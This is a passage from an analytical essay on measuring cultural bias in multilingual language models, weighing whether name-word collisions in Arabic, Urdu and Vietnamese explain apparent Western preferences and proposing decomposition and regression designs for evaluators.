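| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Malayalam | 13.2 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| Gujarati | 14.4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.5 |

The models did better on native entities in 30 of the 36 cases. If they were generally worse at recognising non-Western entities, they should have done better on Western ones in most of these languages.

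Part of the native lead may come from the benchmark itself. Its texts are based on native speakers' social media posts, many of which are about native entities, so the texts may suit those entities better. Many Western entities also had no Wikidata entry in Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi or Gujarati, so annotators had to supply the spelling. Some of these spellings probably appear very rarely in training text. When Naous and colleagues used English translations of the same texts and entities, most gaps were between 1 and 5 points, and neither side led consistently.

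The Japanese results show that a distinctive spelling is not enough for high accuracy. Japanese writers normally spell Western names in katakana, a script used mainly for foreign words, so these names should seldom look like ordinary Japanese words. Yet Qwen extracted only 69.6% of the Western entities from Japanese texts, compared with 88.5% of the Japanese ones.

Camellia also provides a rough check on the idea that names encoded as a single token are harder to recognise. Qwen's tokenizer covers Japanese and Korean characters better than Llama's, so it probably encodes more native names as single tokens. But Qwen extracted nearly as many Korean entities as Llama (91.2% against 91.7%) and only slightly fewer Japanese ones. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways, but it shows no sign that single-token names are much harder to recognise.

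### The exceptions: Vietnamese and Urdu

In Vietnamese and Urdu, Llama and Qwen did better on Western entities, as models often do in Arabic, but Aya and Gemma did not. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Language and model | Native entities | Western entities | Native, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, Llama 3.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
| Vietnamese, Qwen 2.5 | 73.7 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
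| Vietnamese, Aya Expanse | 76.6 | 73.7 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| Vietnamese, Gemma 3 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Urdu, Llama 3.3 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 99.7 | 89.1 |
| Urdu, Qwen 2.5 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 99.8 | 87.6 |
| Urdu, Aya Expanse | 66.7 | 66.5 | 97.6 | 93.1 |
| Urdu, Gemma 3 | 81.8 | 60.6 | 99.5 | 95.0 |

Llama's results in Vietnamese and Urdu resemble its results for Arab locations. When the texts were in Vietnamese instead of English, its accuracy fell by 16.9 points on Vietnamese entities and only 1.4 on Western ones. In Urdu, it fell by 24.2 points on Pakistani entities and 9.0 on Western ones. Collisions could produce this pattern, but that is only a hypothesis for these two languages because Naous and colleagues did not check which Vietnamese or Pakistani entities were ambiguous.

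Names are plausibly easy to confuse with ordinary words in Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script and has no capital letters. *A deep learning approach for Named Entity Recognition in Urdu language* (Anam, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *maqbool*, which is a man's name in "Maqbool is very famous" but an adjective in a sentence that calls Allama Iqbal a famous poet. *Maqbool* is also an ordinary word in Arabic, where it means "accepted", so a multilingual model learns it from Arabic text as well. A person and a place can also share a name. *A Benchmark Dataset and a Framework for Urdu Multimodal Named Entity Recognition* (Ahmad, Zeng and Wan, 2025) gives the example of Asmara, which can be a person or the capital of Eritrea.

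These examples show that collisions exist in Urdu, but not how common they are or how often they mislead a language model. Hindi is a useful comparison because its grammar is very similar to Urdu's and it also lacks capital letters. Names that double as ordinary words seem to be common in the region. *Development of a Dataset and a Deep Learning Baseline Named Entity Recognizer* (2020) reports many such names in three languages related to Hindi and states that many other Indian languages have many of them too. In Bhojpuri, one word is both a type of cloth and the name of a river, and another means "bud" and is also a person's name. Yet in Hindi, all four models did better on Indian entities than on Western ones.

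Collisions could still be worse in Urdu. Urdu writers usually leave out short vowels, as in Arabic, while the Hindi script shows them. More Urdu names may therefore be spelled the same as an unrelated word. Urdu also has fewer resources than Hindi, and a model trained on less Urdu text may be worse at using context to choose between two meanings.

Vietnamese fits the hypothesis less well. It is the only one of the nine languages written in the Latin alphabet, and its writers capitalise the names of people and places. If a lack of capitals were the main reason for a Western lead, Vietnamese should have been the least likely of the nine to have one.

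Vietnamese has another kind of ambiguity, because spaces separate syllables instead of words. *A Fast and Accurate Vietnamese Word Segmenter* (2017) reports that about 85% of Vietnamese words have at least two syllables, while more than 80% of syllables are also words on their own. *A Hybrid Method for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) adds that the same word can be a common noun and part of a proper name. A model may therefore recognise a dish but leave out a syllable of its name that looks like an ordinary word, which exact matching would count as an error. Dish names seem especially prone to this because Vietnamese writers usually put them in lowercase. Western names often keep their original spelling in Vietnamese text, which should make them easier to spot. Naous and colleagues do not report extraction scores for each type of entity, so it is not possible to check whether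 dishes caused the gap.

Missing accents may add to the confusion, since many people type Vietnamese without the marks that show tones and vowels. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, reports that 17.5% of pre-reform wards share a name with a differently spelled ward once the marks are removed. Dropping the marks probably also makes more names look like ordinary words. Even with the marks, 43% of the wards share a name with another ward, but this should matter little for extraction, since a model can copy the name without identifying the ward.

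The differences between models are harder to explain, because all four models read the same names in the same texts and so faced the same ambiguous spellings. Gemma nevertheless extracted 93.9% of the Vietnamese entities, about 19 points more than Llama, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. Gemma may be better at using context in Vietnamese. That would be compatible with collisions as a cause, but collisions would then produce a large gap only in models that read Vietnamese poorly.

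In Urdu, Gemma scored 21.1 points higher on Pakistani entities than on Western ones, mainly because it did poorly on the Western ones, where it scored about 20 points below Llama. Ambiguous Pakistani names probably did not cause those errors.

The small number of native entities adds to the uncertainty. Camellia has 1,018 for Vietnamese and 840 for Urdu, compared with 4,436 for Korean. The Urdu set includes only 11 drinks and 17 cricket clubs, so the tests reused the same few names. If drinks made up a seventh of the tests, four drinks that Llama always missed would lower its accuracy on Pakistani entities by about 5 points, as much as the whole Urdu gap. The Vietnamese gap is nearly three times as large, so a few difficult names are less likely to explain it.

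## Western preference that ambiguity does not explain

A model can misread an ambiguous name only when the name is already in the text, but models also favour Western things when they have to supply the name themselves. When Naous and colleagues gave models Arabic sentences to complete, some models suggested alcoholic drinks even though the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. In the Arab world, going for a drink usually means coffee or tea, and a model can suggest either without resolving an ambiguous name.

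Collisions may still influence such choices, because a model may give a low probability to a dish whose name appears in its training data mostly as an ordinary word.

### The Cultural Bias Score

For CAMeL, Naous and colleagues measured these preferences with the Cultural Bias Score (CBS), the share of paired comparisons in which a model finds the Western entity more probable than the local one in the same blank. For a sentence *t*, with *N* Arab entities *a* and *M* Western entities *b* of the same type, the score is:

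CBS(*t*) = (1 / (*N* × *M*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**[*P*(*b*ⱼ | *t*) > *P*(*a*ᵢ | *t*)]

*P*(*b*ⱼ | *t*) is the probability of the Western entity in the blank, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two Arab and two Western dishes give four comparisons, so if the Western dish is more probable in three of them, the score is 75%. The score for an entity type is the average over many sentences.

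The ideal score is 0% in a sentence that suits only Arab entities, such as one about a visit to an Arab city. A score of 50% means that the model favors Western and Arab entities equally often. A model that scores 40% in such a sentence favors the Arab entity more often than not, but it still uses the context badly.

CAMeL also has neutral sentences, in which either kind of entity would fit. The table gives average scores, in percent, over ten entity categories for some of the models in the study. These models are all old now.

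| Model | Arab context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| ARBERT (Arabic only) | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| JAIS (Arabic and English) | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| XLM-R large (multilingual) | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| AceGPT (Llama 2 with more Arabic) | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 63.5 | 61.7 |

An Arab context should lower the score a great deal, to near zero for a model that uses the context well. Across the 22 model versions in the study, each version's average score was at most 3.2 points lower with an Arab context than with a neutral one, and for five versions it was slightly higher. These small differences mean little because the Arab and neutral sets contain different sentences.

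These results are better evidence that models neglect the context than that they favour Western entities. ARBERT slightly favoured Arab entities in both sets. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM favoured Western entities overall, but preferred the Arab entity in well over a third of comparisons.

When Naous and colleagues put a few other Arab entities in front of the sentence as examples, the score fell for most models, but a special marker with the word "Arab" had little effect. Many models could evidently rank Arab entities higher, but the sentence alone was not enough to prompt this.

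The averages also hide large differences between entity types. XLM-R preferred Western women's names in only 39% of comparisons, but it preferred churches to mosques in 84%, in sentences such as one about night prayers during Ramadan. That looks like a severe failure, because such a context clearly calls for a mosque.

Part of the remaining Western preference may come from CAMeL's entity lists. All of the mosques came from Wikidata, while most of the churches came from Arabic web text. A church on the list has therefore usually appeared in ordinary Arabic writing, whereas a mosque with a Wikidata entry may hardly appear anywhere else. The CBS gives an obscure mosque the same weight as a famous one. If one list contains more obscure entities than the other, even a model whose predictions don't depend on origin will not score 50%.

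### Names that consist of several tokens

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, so computing the CBS for a name with several tokens requires combining their probabilities into one number. Naous and colleagues averaged over a name's tokens for CAMeL, without specifying which kind of average, but multiplied the probabilities for Camellia, the later benchmark of nine Asian languages.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose an Arab name is a single token with a probability of 0.01, and a Western name is three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.95. The Western name's first token is unlikely, but the other two are easy to predict once it appears.

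| Method | Arab name | Western name | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.01 | 0.000855 | Arab |
| Geometric mean | 0.01 | 0.095 | Western |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.01 | 0.617 | Western |

The product of a name's token probabilities is the probability that the model would write the whole name at that point. By this measure, the Arab name is almost twelve times as probable as the Western one. Both averages favour the Western name only because its last two tokens are predictable.

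This matters for Arabic because Arab names that are also common words are often single tokens, while less common Western names tend to be split. Averaging may therefore have raised the scores in CAMeL, especially for ambiguous Arab entities. Part of the measured preference would then reflect spelling and tokenisation, even if the model was unlikely to write the Western name.

Multiplying the token probabilities has the opposite drawback. Each additional token can only lower the product, so long names are at a disadvantage whatever their origin. Neither method ranks names neutrally, though the product at least corresponds to how likely the model is to generate the whole name.

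When probabilities were multiplied, average scores in Camellia were mostly between 30% and 40% in sentences that suited only the local culture. The models thus preferred the native entity in most comparisons, which is hard to call a general preference for the West. But the scores were far above the 0–5% that Naous and colleagues expected of a good model. They were also only slightly lower than in neutral sentences, so the clearest weakness was again the models' use of context.

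Scores again varied widely by type. Some models scored close to 5% on food in Chinese and Urdu, and some close to 75% on authors in Japanese and Vietnamese. The improvement on CAMeL could be due to newer models, different languages or the change in scoring.

Qwen had the lowest scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues compared it with Llama and found that the model whose tokenizer covered more of a language's script generally had the lower score in that language. They take good coverage as a sign that the developers had more text in that language. Coverage may also have a more direct effect, because a tokenizer with more Korean tokens splits Korean names into fewer pieces, and fewer pieces mean a higher probability when the pieces' probabilities are multiplied.

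### Scores in English

If ambiguity between Arabic words lowered the probability that models assign to Arab entities, the CBS should fall when the same sentences and entities are in English. Naous and Xu found that it did in nearly all cases with CAMeL-2. For names and locations, the English scores were between 15% and 30%, well below the Arabic scores.

The improvement fits the earlier finding that, in Arabic, the CBS was highest for Arab entities whose strings were extremely frequent. But models have far more English text to learn from, so the improvement may simply reflect better use of context in English, whether or not a name is ambiguous.

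Food and drink were the exception, since models had trouble with them in both Arabic and English. This is one of the clearest signs of a Western preference that Arabic spelling does not explain. Words for Arab foods vary much less in their grammatical roles in English than in Arabic, so if ambiguity were the main problem, scores for food should have improved in English too.

The models' English training text may mention too few Arab dishes. Spelling could also contribute, because English writers spell makloube in several ways, including "maqluba", and the model divides its probability among them. The benchmark tests only one spelling, so makloube could score lower than lasagna even if its spellings were more probable in total. That would be a scoring problem more than a preference. However, Arab first names also have several English spellings, and they did better.

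In Camellia, switching to English instead raised the average scores to between 40% and 70%. Naous and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had seen too little English text about Asian entities. Multiplying token probabilities, which tends to favor names with fewer tokens, may have added to the rise. A Western first name is often one or two tokens in English, while a Korean or Gujarati name in Latin letters may need more. In the Asian scripts, the Western name is more likely to need more tokens.

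Naous and Xu do not state how they combined tokens, so their English scores are not directly comparable with those from Camellia. The Asian results still show that English does not reliably reduce Western preference. A lower score in English is therefore not a general sign that ambiguity raised the score in the other language.

### Stories about Arab and Western characters

Some differences appear in what a model writes about a person after it has treated a word as a name. For CAMeL, Naous and colleagues asked models in Arabic to write stories about characters with Arab or Western first names from the benchmark. They extracted the adjectives with Farasa, a program that labels parts of speech, and calculated how strongly each was associated with one group of stories. They then looked for stereotypes among the 50 adjectives most typical of each group.

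In all the models, "poor" and words for traditional values were more typical of stories about Arab characters. "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about men with Western names, and words for likeable or high-status people were more typical of stories about Western characters of both sexes. Naous and colleagues also read stories containing these adjectives and found that many of those about Arab characters began with the character being born into a poor and modest family, an opening that was less common for Western characters.

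Ambiguity could affect this result in two ways. Many Arab first names are also adjectives, such as Karim, which means "generous". A model might base a character's personality on the name's meaning, as a human author might. The software could also wrongly tag the name itself as an adjective and count it every time it appears in the story. Naous and Xu later used the same software to measure how often Arab names serve as adjectives, and it tagged many occurrences of the names as adjectives.

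The meanings of Arab names may explain why "generous" was among the typical adjectives in stories about Arab women. They are unlikely to explain "poor", because parents rarely give a child a name with that meaning, and the models used the word in the story openings to describe the family's circumstances. The prompt also states that the word is a character's name, which leaves little room for confusion. The link between Arab names and poverty is therefore good evidence of a learned association.

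The source of the association is harder to identify. Models may have learned it from prejudiced text, from news about poverty in Arab countries or from Arabic stories with humble heroes. The odds ratio that Naous and colleagues used measures only which group an adjective is more typical of, so an adjective can be three times as typical of one group and still appear in few of its stories.

### Errors in judging sentiment

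Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, gives less consistent results. For CAMeL, Naous and colleagues had annotators label the sentiment of each sentence, then filled its blank with 50 Arab entities and 50 Western ones, producing about 12,000 sentences for each origin. Since the rest of the sentence was identical, only the entity could have changed the model's answer.

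Nearly all the models made more false negative errors on sentences with Arab entities, which Naous and colleagues interpret as the models falsely associating these entities with negative sentiment. False positives showed no clear trend, and overall F1 scores hardly differed between sentences with Arab and Western entities.

A collision could easily make a model's sentiment label differ from the annotators', for example if the model interprets a woman's name as "beautiful" or a dish as "flipped". But Arab first names tend to have flattering meanings, so misreading them should make a sentence seem more positive. Collisions are therefore a poor explanation for extra negative errors on names, though they could still matter for dishes and places.

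The training data is another possible cause. Naous and colleagues trained most of the models for this task on Arabic hotel reviews. If guests complained more about hotels in some cities than in others, the models could have learned to associate the names of those cities with complaints. Naous and colleagues note that such datasets may amplify unfairness.

In Camellia, sentiment associations differed between model families. Llama and Gemma generally associated Western entities with negative sentiment more than they did native ones, the reverse of the Arabic result. Qwen often associated Asian entities with positive sentiment, particularly in Indian languages. Naous and colleagues asked these models to classify each sentence without first training them on reviews.

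The ordinary meaning of a name may have contributed to Qwen's result. Khushi, for instance, is both a popular Indian girl's name and the Hindi word for "happiness". But all the models were tested on the same kinds of names, so ambiguity alone does not explain why their leanings differed. Gemma's leaning also remained broadly similar in English, where most of the Asian names have no second meaning. A general preference for the West does not explain the differences either, because two of the model families were harsher on Western entities.

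### Western content in Arabic text

Models trained only on Arabic can still learn from a great deal of text about the West. Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text that developers commonly use for training. They trained a 4-gram model on each collection and calculated its CBS on the sentences with an Arab context. A 4-gram model is a simple program that predicts the next word from the previous three by counting how often each sequence occurs.

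Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western source, followed by international news and general web text. Local Arab news and Twitter posts scored as the least Western. Naous and colleagues point out that many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects. Wikipedia's score may surprise developers, who often treat it as one of the best sources of training text.

Wikidata, which is closely linked to Wikipedia, has a similar imbalance, as shown by CAMeL's list of Western cities, which is much longer than its list of Arab cities. This difference in length does not depend on how a model reads an ambiguous word, but it may exaggerate the imbalance a little, since Wikidata may count a small American town as a "city" but not an Arab village of the same size.

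The ranking of the six collections is less certain. A 4-gram model counts strings without regard to meaning, so an ordinary adjective can add to the count of a dish with the same spelling, which would make a collection look more Arab than it is. Many entities will also never have followed the exact three words before the blank. If a model gives both entities a probability of zero, the formula counts the comparison as one in which the Western entity was not preferred. Sparse data could therefore lower a collection's score, and Naous and colleagues do not report how often such ties occurred.

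Neither problem could create the Western articles in Arabic Wikipedia. They affect how much the scores reveal about the differences between collections.

Some Western content may reach Arabic web text through machine translation from English. Naous and colleagues looked for traces of this in the use of the pronoun "I", which English requires but Arabic writers usually omit because the verb already indicates the speaker. If models associate the unnecessary pronoun with translated text, removing it should reduce their preference for Western entities.

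The score fell for eight of the ten multilingual model versions, but six of these falls were about half a point or less, too small to mean much. The largest fall, 3.94 points for BLOOM, is doubtful because Naous and colleagues give BLOOM's starting score as 65.62%, but the scores they list for the individual entity types average only about 62.1%. The idea is reasonable, but this experiment gives it little support.

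### Defaults when the prompt names no culture

Newer models also have cultural defaults, though these are not always Western. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose among options from 12 cultures without any information about the user. They chose the British option 18.2% of the time and the American one 17.0%, whereas an even spread would have given each culture 8.3%.

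A model can have such a default even when it encodes information about other cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) describes a simple classifier that predicted the country associated with a cultural statement from the internal representations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The classifier scored 53.2% on a measure where chance was 4.5%. Gemma 2 evidently encoded a good deal about different cultures, but when a prompt did not specify one, its answers were overwhelmingly about English-speaking cultures.

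Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) found a different pattern in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", in each of 24 languages and told the models to choose the place themselves. Another model identified the countries in the answers.

Most references were to countries where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. For Arabic questions, it was 69%. Of the remaining countries, Japan and the United States received the most references. The answers to the Arabic questions contained 504 references to Japan and 396 to the United States.

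These results are difficult to reconcile with a simple preference for the West. The most common default in Arabic was an Arabic-speaking country, and the most common foreign default was Japan. Unlike text infilling, the task lets the model choose any place and discuss whatever it has the most information about. A model could pick Morocco when asked about traditional dances and still assign lasagna a higher probability than majboos in a sentence about an Arab grandmother.

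Word-sense collisions can hardly explain these choices. A country is usually easy to name unambiguously, and nothing about the spelling of Arabic words would lead a model to choose Japan.

### The stage of training at which preferences appear

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict words in a huge amount of text. During post-training, which often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Most explanations of cultural gaps, including Li and colleagues', focus on pretraining.

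Fernandez de Landa and colleagues instead found that the cultural preferences they studied first became clear after supervised fine-tuning. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a similar conclusion about geopolitics. They compared seven pretrained models with the chat versions their developers made from them. The models read about disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, to avoid measuring a preference for the first answer.

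Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral, while the chat versions had stronger preferences. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the pretrained model was about evenly balanced between China and other countries but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. After post-training, the models from all three Western developers became less favourable to China, and those from three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable.

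This is strong evidence that post-training can change how a model treats countries, but it does not show that pretraining created no preference. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a pretrained model may have associations that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. The pretrained version of Mistral, for example, almost never answered with either of the two letters offered, so its apparent neutrality means little. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and taking China's side in a dispute is very different from expecting a Chinese dish in a sentence.

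Although the score they use has flaws, older results from CAMeL show that preferences between entities can arise without post-training. ARBERT and XLM-R were trained only to predict missing words, never to follow instructions. In sentences about Arab culture, ARBERT preferred Western clothing to Arab clothing in about 62% of comparisons, and XLM-R did so in 66–71%.

CAMeL also tests both mT5 and Aya, a version of mT5 fine-tuned on instructions in 101 languages. In Arab contexts, the average CBS barely changed after fine-tuning, from 48.8% to 50.7%. But the score rose from 48% to 63% for men's clothing and from 47% to 56% for men's names, while it fell from 51% to 44% for food. One pair of models is only weak evidence, but fine-tuning seems to have moved different preferences in different directions, which an average would conceal.

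Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026) examined the training data itself, using a language model to tag more than 5.6 million samples from popular datasets for cultural content and checking some of the tags by hand. The share of cultural content was much higher in pretraining data than in post-training data, which contains a lot of mathematics and code. Datasets with more languages covered more places, but beyond a point, adding languages did not increase the share of cultural content.

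Some places appeared far more often than others, but the imbalance did not simply favour the West. India was the most common location in the cultural content, and China and the United States also ranked high. In one large pretraining dataset, the 50 most common locations included only one country each from Africa, North America and South America.

These figures describe the data, and Cohere did not measure which culture a model trained on it would prefer. Less cultural content in post-training could leave patterns learned in pretraining in place, or it could give a few examples more influence. It might also make a model worse at cultural tasks without biasing it towards any culture.

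Cohere's researchers tested one remedy by fine-tuning a small model on data with explicit markers describing each sample's cultural content, without changing the mix of samples. The model's results improved by 8% on NormAd, a benchmark of social norms, and by 6% on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Training on a larger share of cultural data without markers gave smaller gains and made the model worse at general tasks. So, at least for those benchmarks, a model could learn more from the cultural examples already in its training data.

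## How an evaluator can tell the explanations apart

An accuracy gap can appear even when a model treats Arab and Western entities alike. Suppose a model recognises 90% of unambiguous entities and 70% of ambiguous ones, whatever their origin. If half of the Arab entities are ambiguous, Arab accuracy is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80%. If no Western entity is ambiguous, Western accuracy is 90%, which is 10 points higher.

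The example is invented, but 70% and 90% are close to the largest models' scores on ambiguous and unambiguous Arab places in the dictionary test. An evaluator who sees only the 10-point gap cannot tell this model from one that does 10 points worse on every Arab entity.

### Decomposing the gap

Demographers and economists have a standard method for such comparisons. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who asked in 1955 how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their composition, since one population may be older. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published regression versions for differences in wages. Kitagawa's method and the regression versions give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is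 linear. Here the outcome is whether an answer is correct and ambiguity is a category, so the results are identical if the regression is linear.

For entities, let *W*ₖ and *A*ₖ be a model's accuracy on Western and Arab entities in category *k* (ambiguous or unambiguous), and let *w*ₖ and *a*ₖ be the share of each origin's entities in that category. Kitagawa's formula is then:

Gap = Σₖ (*w*ₖ − *a*ₖ) × (*W*ₖ + *A*ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (*W*ₖ − *A*ₖ) × (*w*ₖ + *a*ₖ)/2

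The first sum is the "explained" part, which arises because more Arab entities than Western ones are ambiguous. The second is the "unexplained" part, which arises because the model does better on entities of one origin than the other within the same category. The unexplained part can include more than favouritism. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender differences in the UK, notes that this part also contains the effects of unmeasured factors. For Arab villages, those would include their obscurity.

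The calculation needs only accuracies and shares, so an evaluator could do it from published averages. However, the formula requires a Western accuracy for ambiguous entities, and the example has none because no Western entity is ambiguous. The table shows how many of the 10 points ambiguity would explain for three possible values of that accuracy. Kitagawa's formula averages the two origins' accuracies, while other versions use only one origin's accuracies as the reference.

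| Western accuracy on ambiguous entities | Average as reference | Western as reference | Arab as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If the model would recognise 90% of ambiguous Western names, ambiguity explains either all of the gap or none of it, depending on which group is used as the reference. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns of this kind of reversal.

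With Arab accuracies as the reference, the calculation doesn't need the missing accuracy on ambiguous Western names, because that number is multiplied by a Western share of zero. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, point out that using the disadvantaged group as the reference is convenient when some of its members have no counterpart in the other group. But the calculation then attributes the whole 20-point loss on ambiguous Arab names to ambiguity, and would do so even if the model read ambiguous Western names perfectly.

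Flachaire and Picard describe two common ways to handle cases that have no counterpart. Trimming drops them, which here would discard every ambiguous Arab name and leave only Beirut and Denver to compare. Extrapolation here means guessing the missing accuracy. An evaluator who makes the obvious guess, that ambiguity also lowers accuracy for Western names by 20 points, would be assuming the answer to the question under study.

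Economists often cannot avoid this problem. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55% of women in the private sector could not be matched to a man on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages. An evaluator of language models is in a better position, because some Western names are ambiguous.

### The two-by-two design

Ben (بن, also "son of") and Yvonne (also "iPhone") are two of the Western names that can collide in Arabic. Naous and Xu did not test such names, but suggest that others could use their benchmark to do so. That would make it possible to cross origin with ambiguity, as in this proposed design:

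| Origin | Unambiguous in Arabic | Ambiguous in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | Beirut | Jeddah ("grandmother") |
| Western | Denver | Lille ("night") |

In Arabic, the French city of Lille is spelled the same as the word for "night", and Cannes is spelled the same as "was", one of the most common words in the language. The first name Sam is spelled the same as "poisonous". An evaluator could find more matches by taking each Western entity in CAMeL-2 and looking up its Arabic spelling in the dictionary that Naous and Xu used for Arab places.

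Yvonne belongs in a separate group because its second meaning is another name, which makes it more like Charlotte than Jeddah. It also matches "iPhone" only because many Arabic writers leave off the small mark that distinguishes the usual spellings of the two words. Ben can also mean "son of", which often appears inside Arab names, so a model could take it for part of a longer name.

The four groups should be alike in other respects. Lille and Cannes are famous, so comparing them with Djedida would confuse the effect of origin with the effect of obscurity. Jeddah is a fairer match. The names' ordinary meanings should also be about equally common, which they were not in the hospital-records study.

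String frequency alone is not enough to determine how well known a place is, but checking a small sample of the string's occurrences can help. Suppose a string occurs a million times in a corpus, and four of 200 sampled occurrences refer to a city. The corpus then mentions the city roughly 20,000 times. For a village like Djedida, a sample of 200 might contain no mentions, which would show only that they are rare.

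An and Rudinger already crossed two properties of names, demographic group and number of tokens. They then tried to guess a name's group from the pattern of wrong answers it led to. If a model treated two groups alike, the guesses should have been right about half the time, but for nearly all pairs of groups they were almost always right.

The invented accuracies below illustrate results the design could produce. The last column gives the accuracy gap on an ordinary benchmark if half of its Arab entities and none of its Western ones were ambiguous.

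| Pattern | Arab, unambiguous | Arab, ambiguous | Western, unambiguous | Western, ambiguous | Gap on an ordinary benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Origin only | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Collision hurts only Arab names | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Three different models would have the same 10-point gap. The dictionary test makes "origin only" unlikely for the models Naous and Xu studied. But it cannot distinguish "collision only" from "collision hurts only Arab names", because the two patterns differ only for ambiguous Western names.

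If a model read Lille as a city but Jeddah as a grandmother in the same sentence, ambiguity would be necessary for the error but would not fully explain it. The model might favour Western readings whenever a text is unclear. Or it might have learned more about Lille from text in other languages, so the result would not prove favouritism.

The same test can be run in English, where ambiguous Western names such as Austin and Virginia are easy to find and ambiguous Arab names such as Asia are rare. If ambiguity causes the apparent bias, models should recognise ambiguous names of either origin less reliably than unambiguous names of the same origin, particularly in text without capitals.

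### A regression for the design

Averages for the four groups ignore the fact that some names and some texts are harder than others. A logistic regression can account for this. For entity *i* in text *j*, it models the probability *p*ᵢⱼ of a correct answer:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ Arabᵢ + β₂ Ambiguousᵢ + β₃ (Arabᵢ × Ambiguousᵢ) + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Arabᵢ is 1 for an Arab entity and 0 for a Western one, and Ambiguousᵢ is 1 for an ambiguous entity and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the difference between unambiguous Arab and unambiguous Western entities, β₂ is the effect of ambiguity on Western entities, and β₃ is how much that effect differs for Arab ones. The random effects *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ allow each entity and each text to be easier or harder than average.

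Leaving the random effects aside, the four invented patterns correspond to these coefficients:

| Pattern | β₁ (Arab) | β₂ (ambiguous) | β₃ (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 0 | −1.35 | 0 |
| Origin only | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −0.81 | −1.35 | 0.37 |
| Collision hurts only Arab names | 0 | 0 | −1.35 |

The interaction in the third row is positive even though ambiguity lowers accuracy by 20 points for both origins, because a fall from 80% to 60% is smaller in log-odds than a fall from 90% to 70%. Since an interaction can appear on one scale and not the other, an evaluator should report the predicted accuracies along with the coefficients.

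The random effect for entities prevents false confidence from repeated failures on the same name. If a model always reads Jeddah as "grandmother", failures in 15 texts provide little more evidence about ambiguous names in general than one failure does, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of names tested.

Suppose accuracy on individual names varies with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 names in each group, the 95% margin for the interaction is about 10 points either way. If the evaluator can find only ten ambiguous Western names, the margin grows to about 18 points, no matter how many texts each name appears in. Ten names might be enough to show whether ambiguity lowers accuracy on Western names at all, but not whether it lowers accuracy on them slightly less than on Arab names.

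Some texts, like the one about Sheikh Bahaa, also suit one origin better than the other. A fuller version of the regression would let the effect of origin vary from text to text.

### Controls that remove part of the effect

Token count and string frequency are both related to accuracy, but adding either to the regression can remove part of the effect of ambiguity. A string like *jdyda* is a single token because its ordinary meaning makes it common, so being a single token may be one way that ambiguity lowers accuracy.

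Suppose 80% of ambiguous names and 20% of unambiguous ones are single tokens, and the model has these accuracies:

| | One token | Several tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 66 | 76 | 68 |
| Unambiguous | 80 | 90 | 88 |

Ambiguous names trail by 20 points overall but by only 14 among names with the same number of tokens, so an evaluator who controls for token count would report 14. The other 6 points arise because ambiguous names are more often single tokens. If they are single tokens because they are also ordinary words, those 6 points are part of the total effect of the ambiguity.

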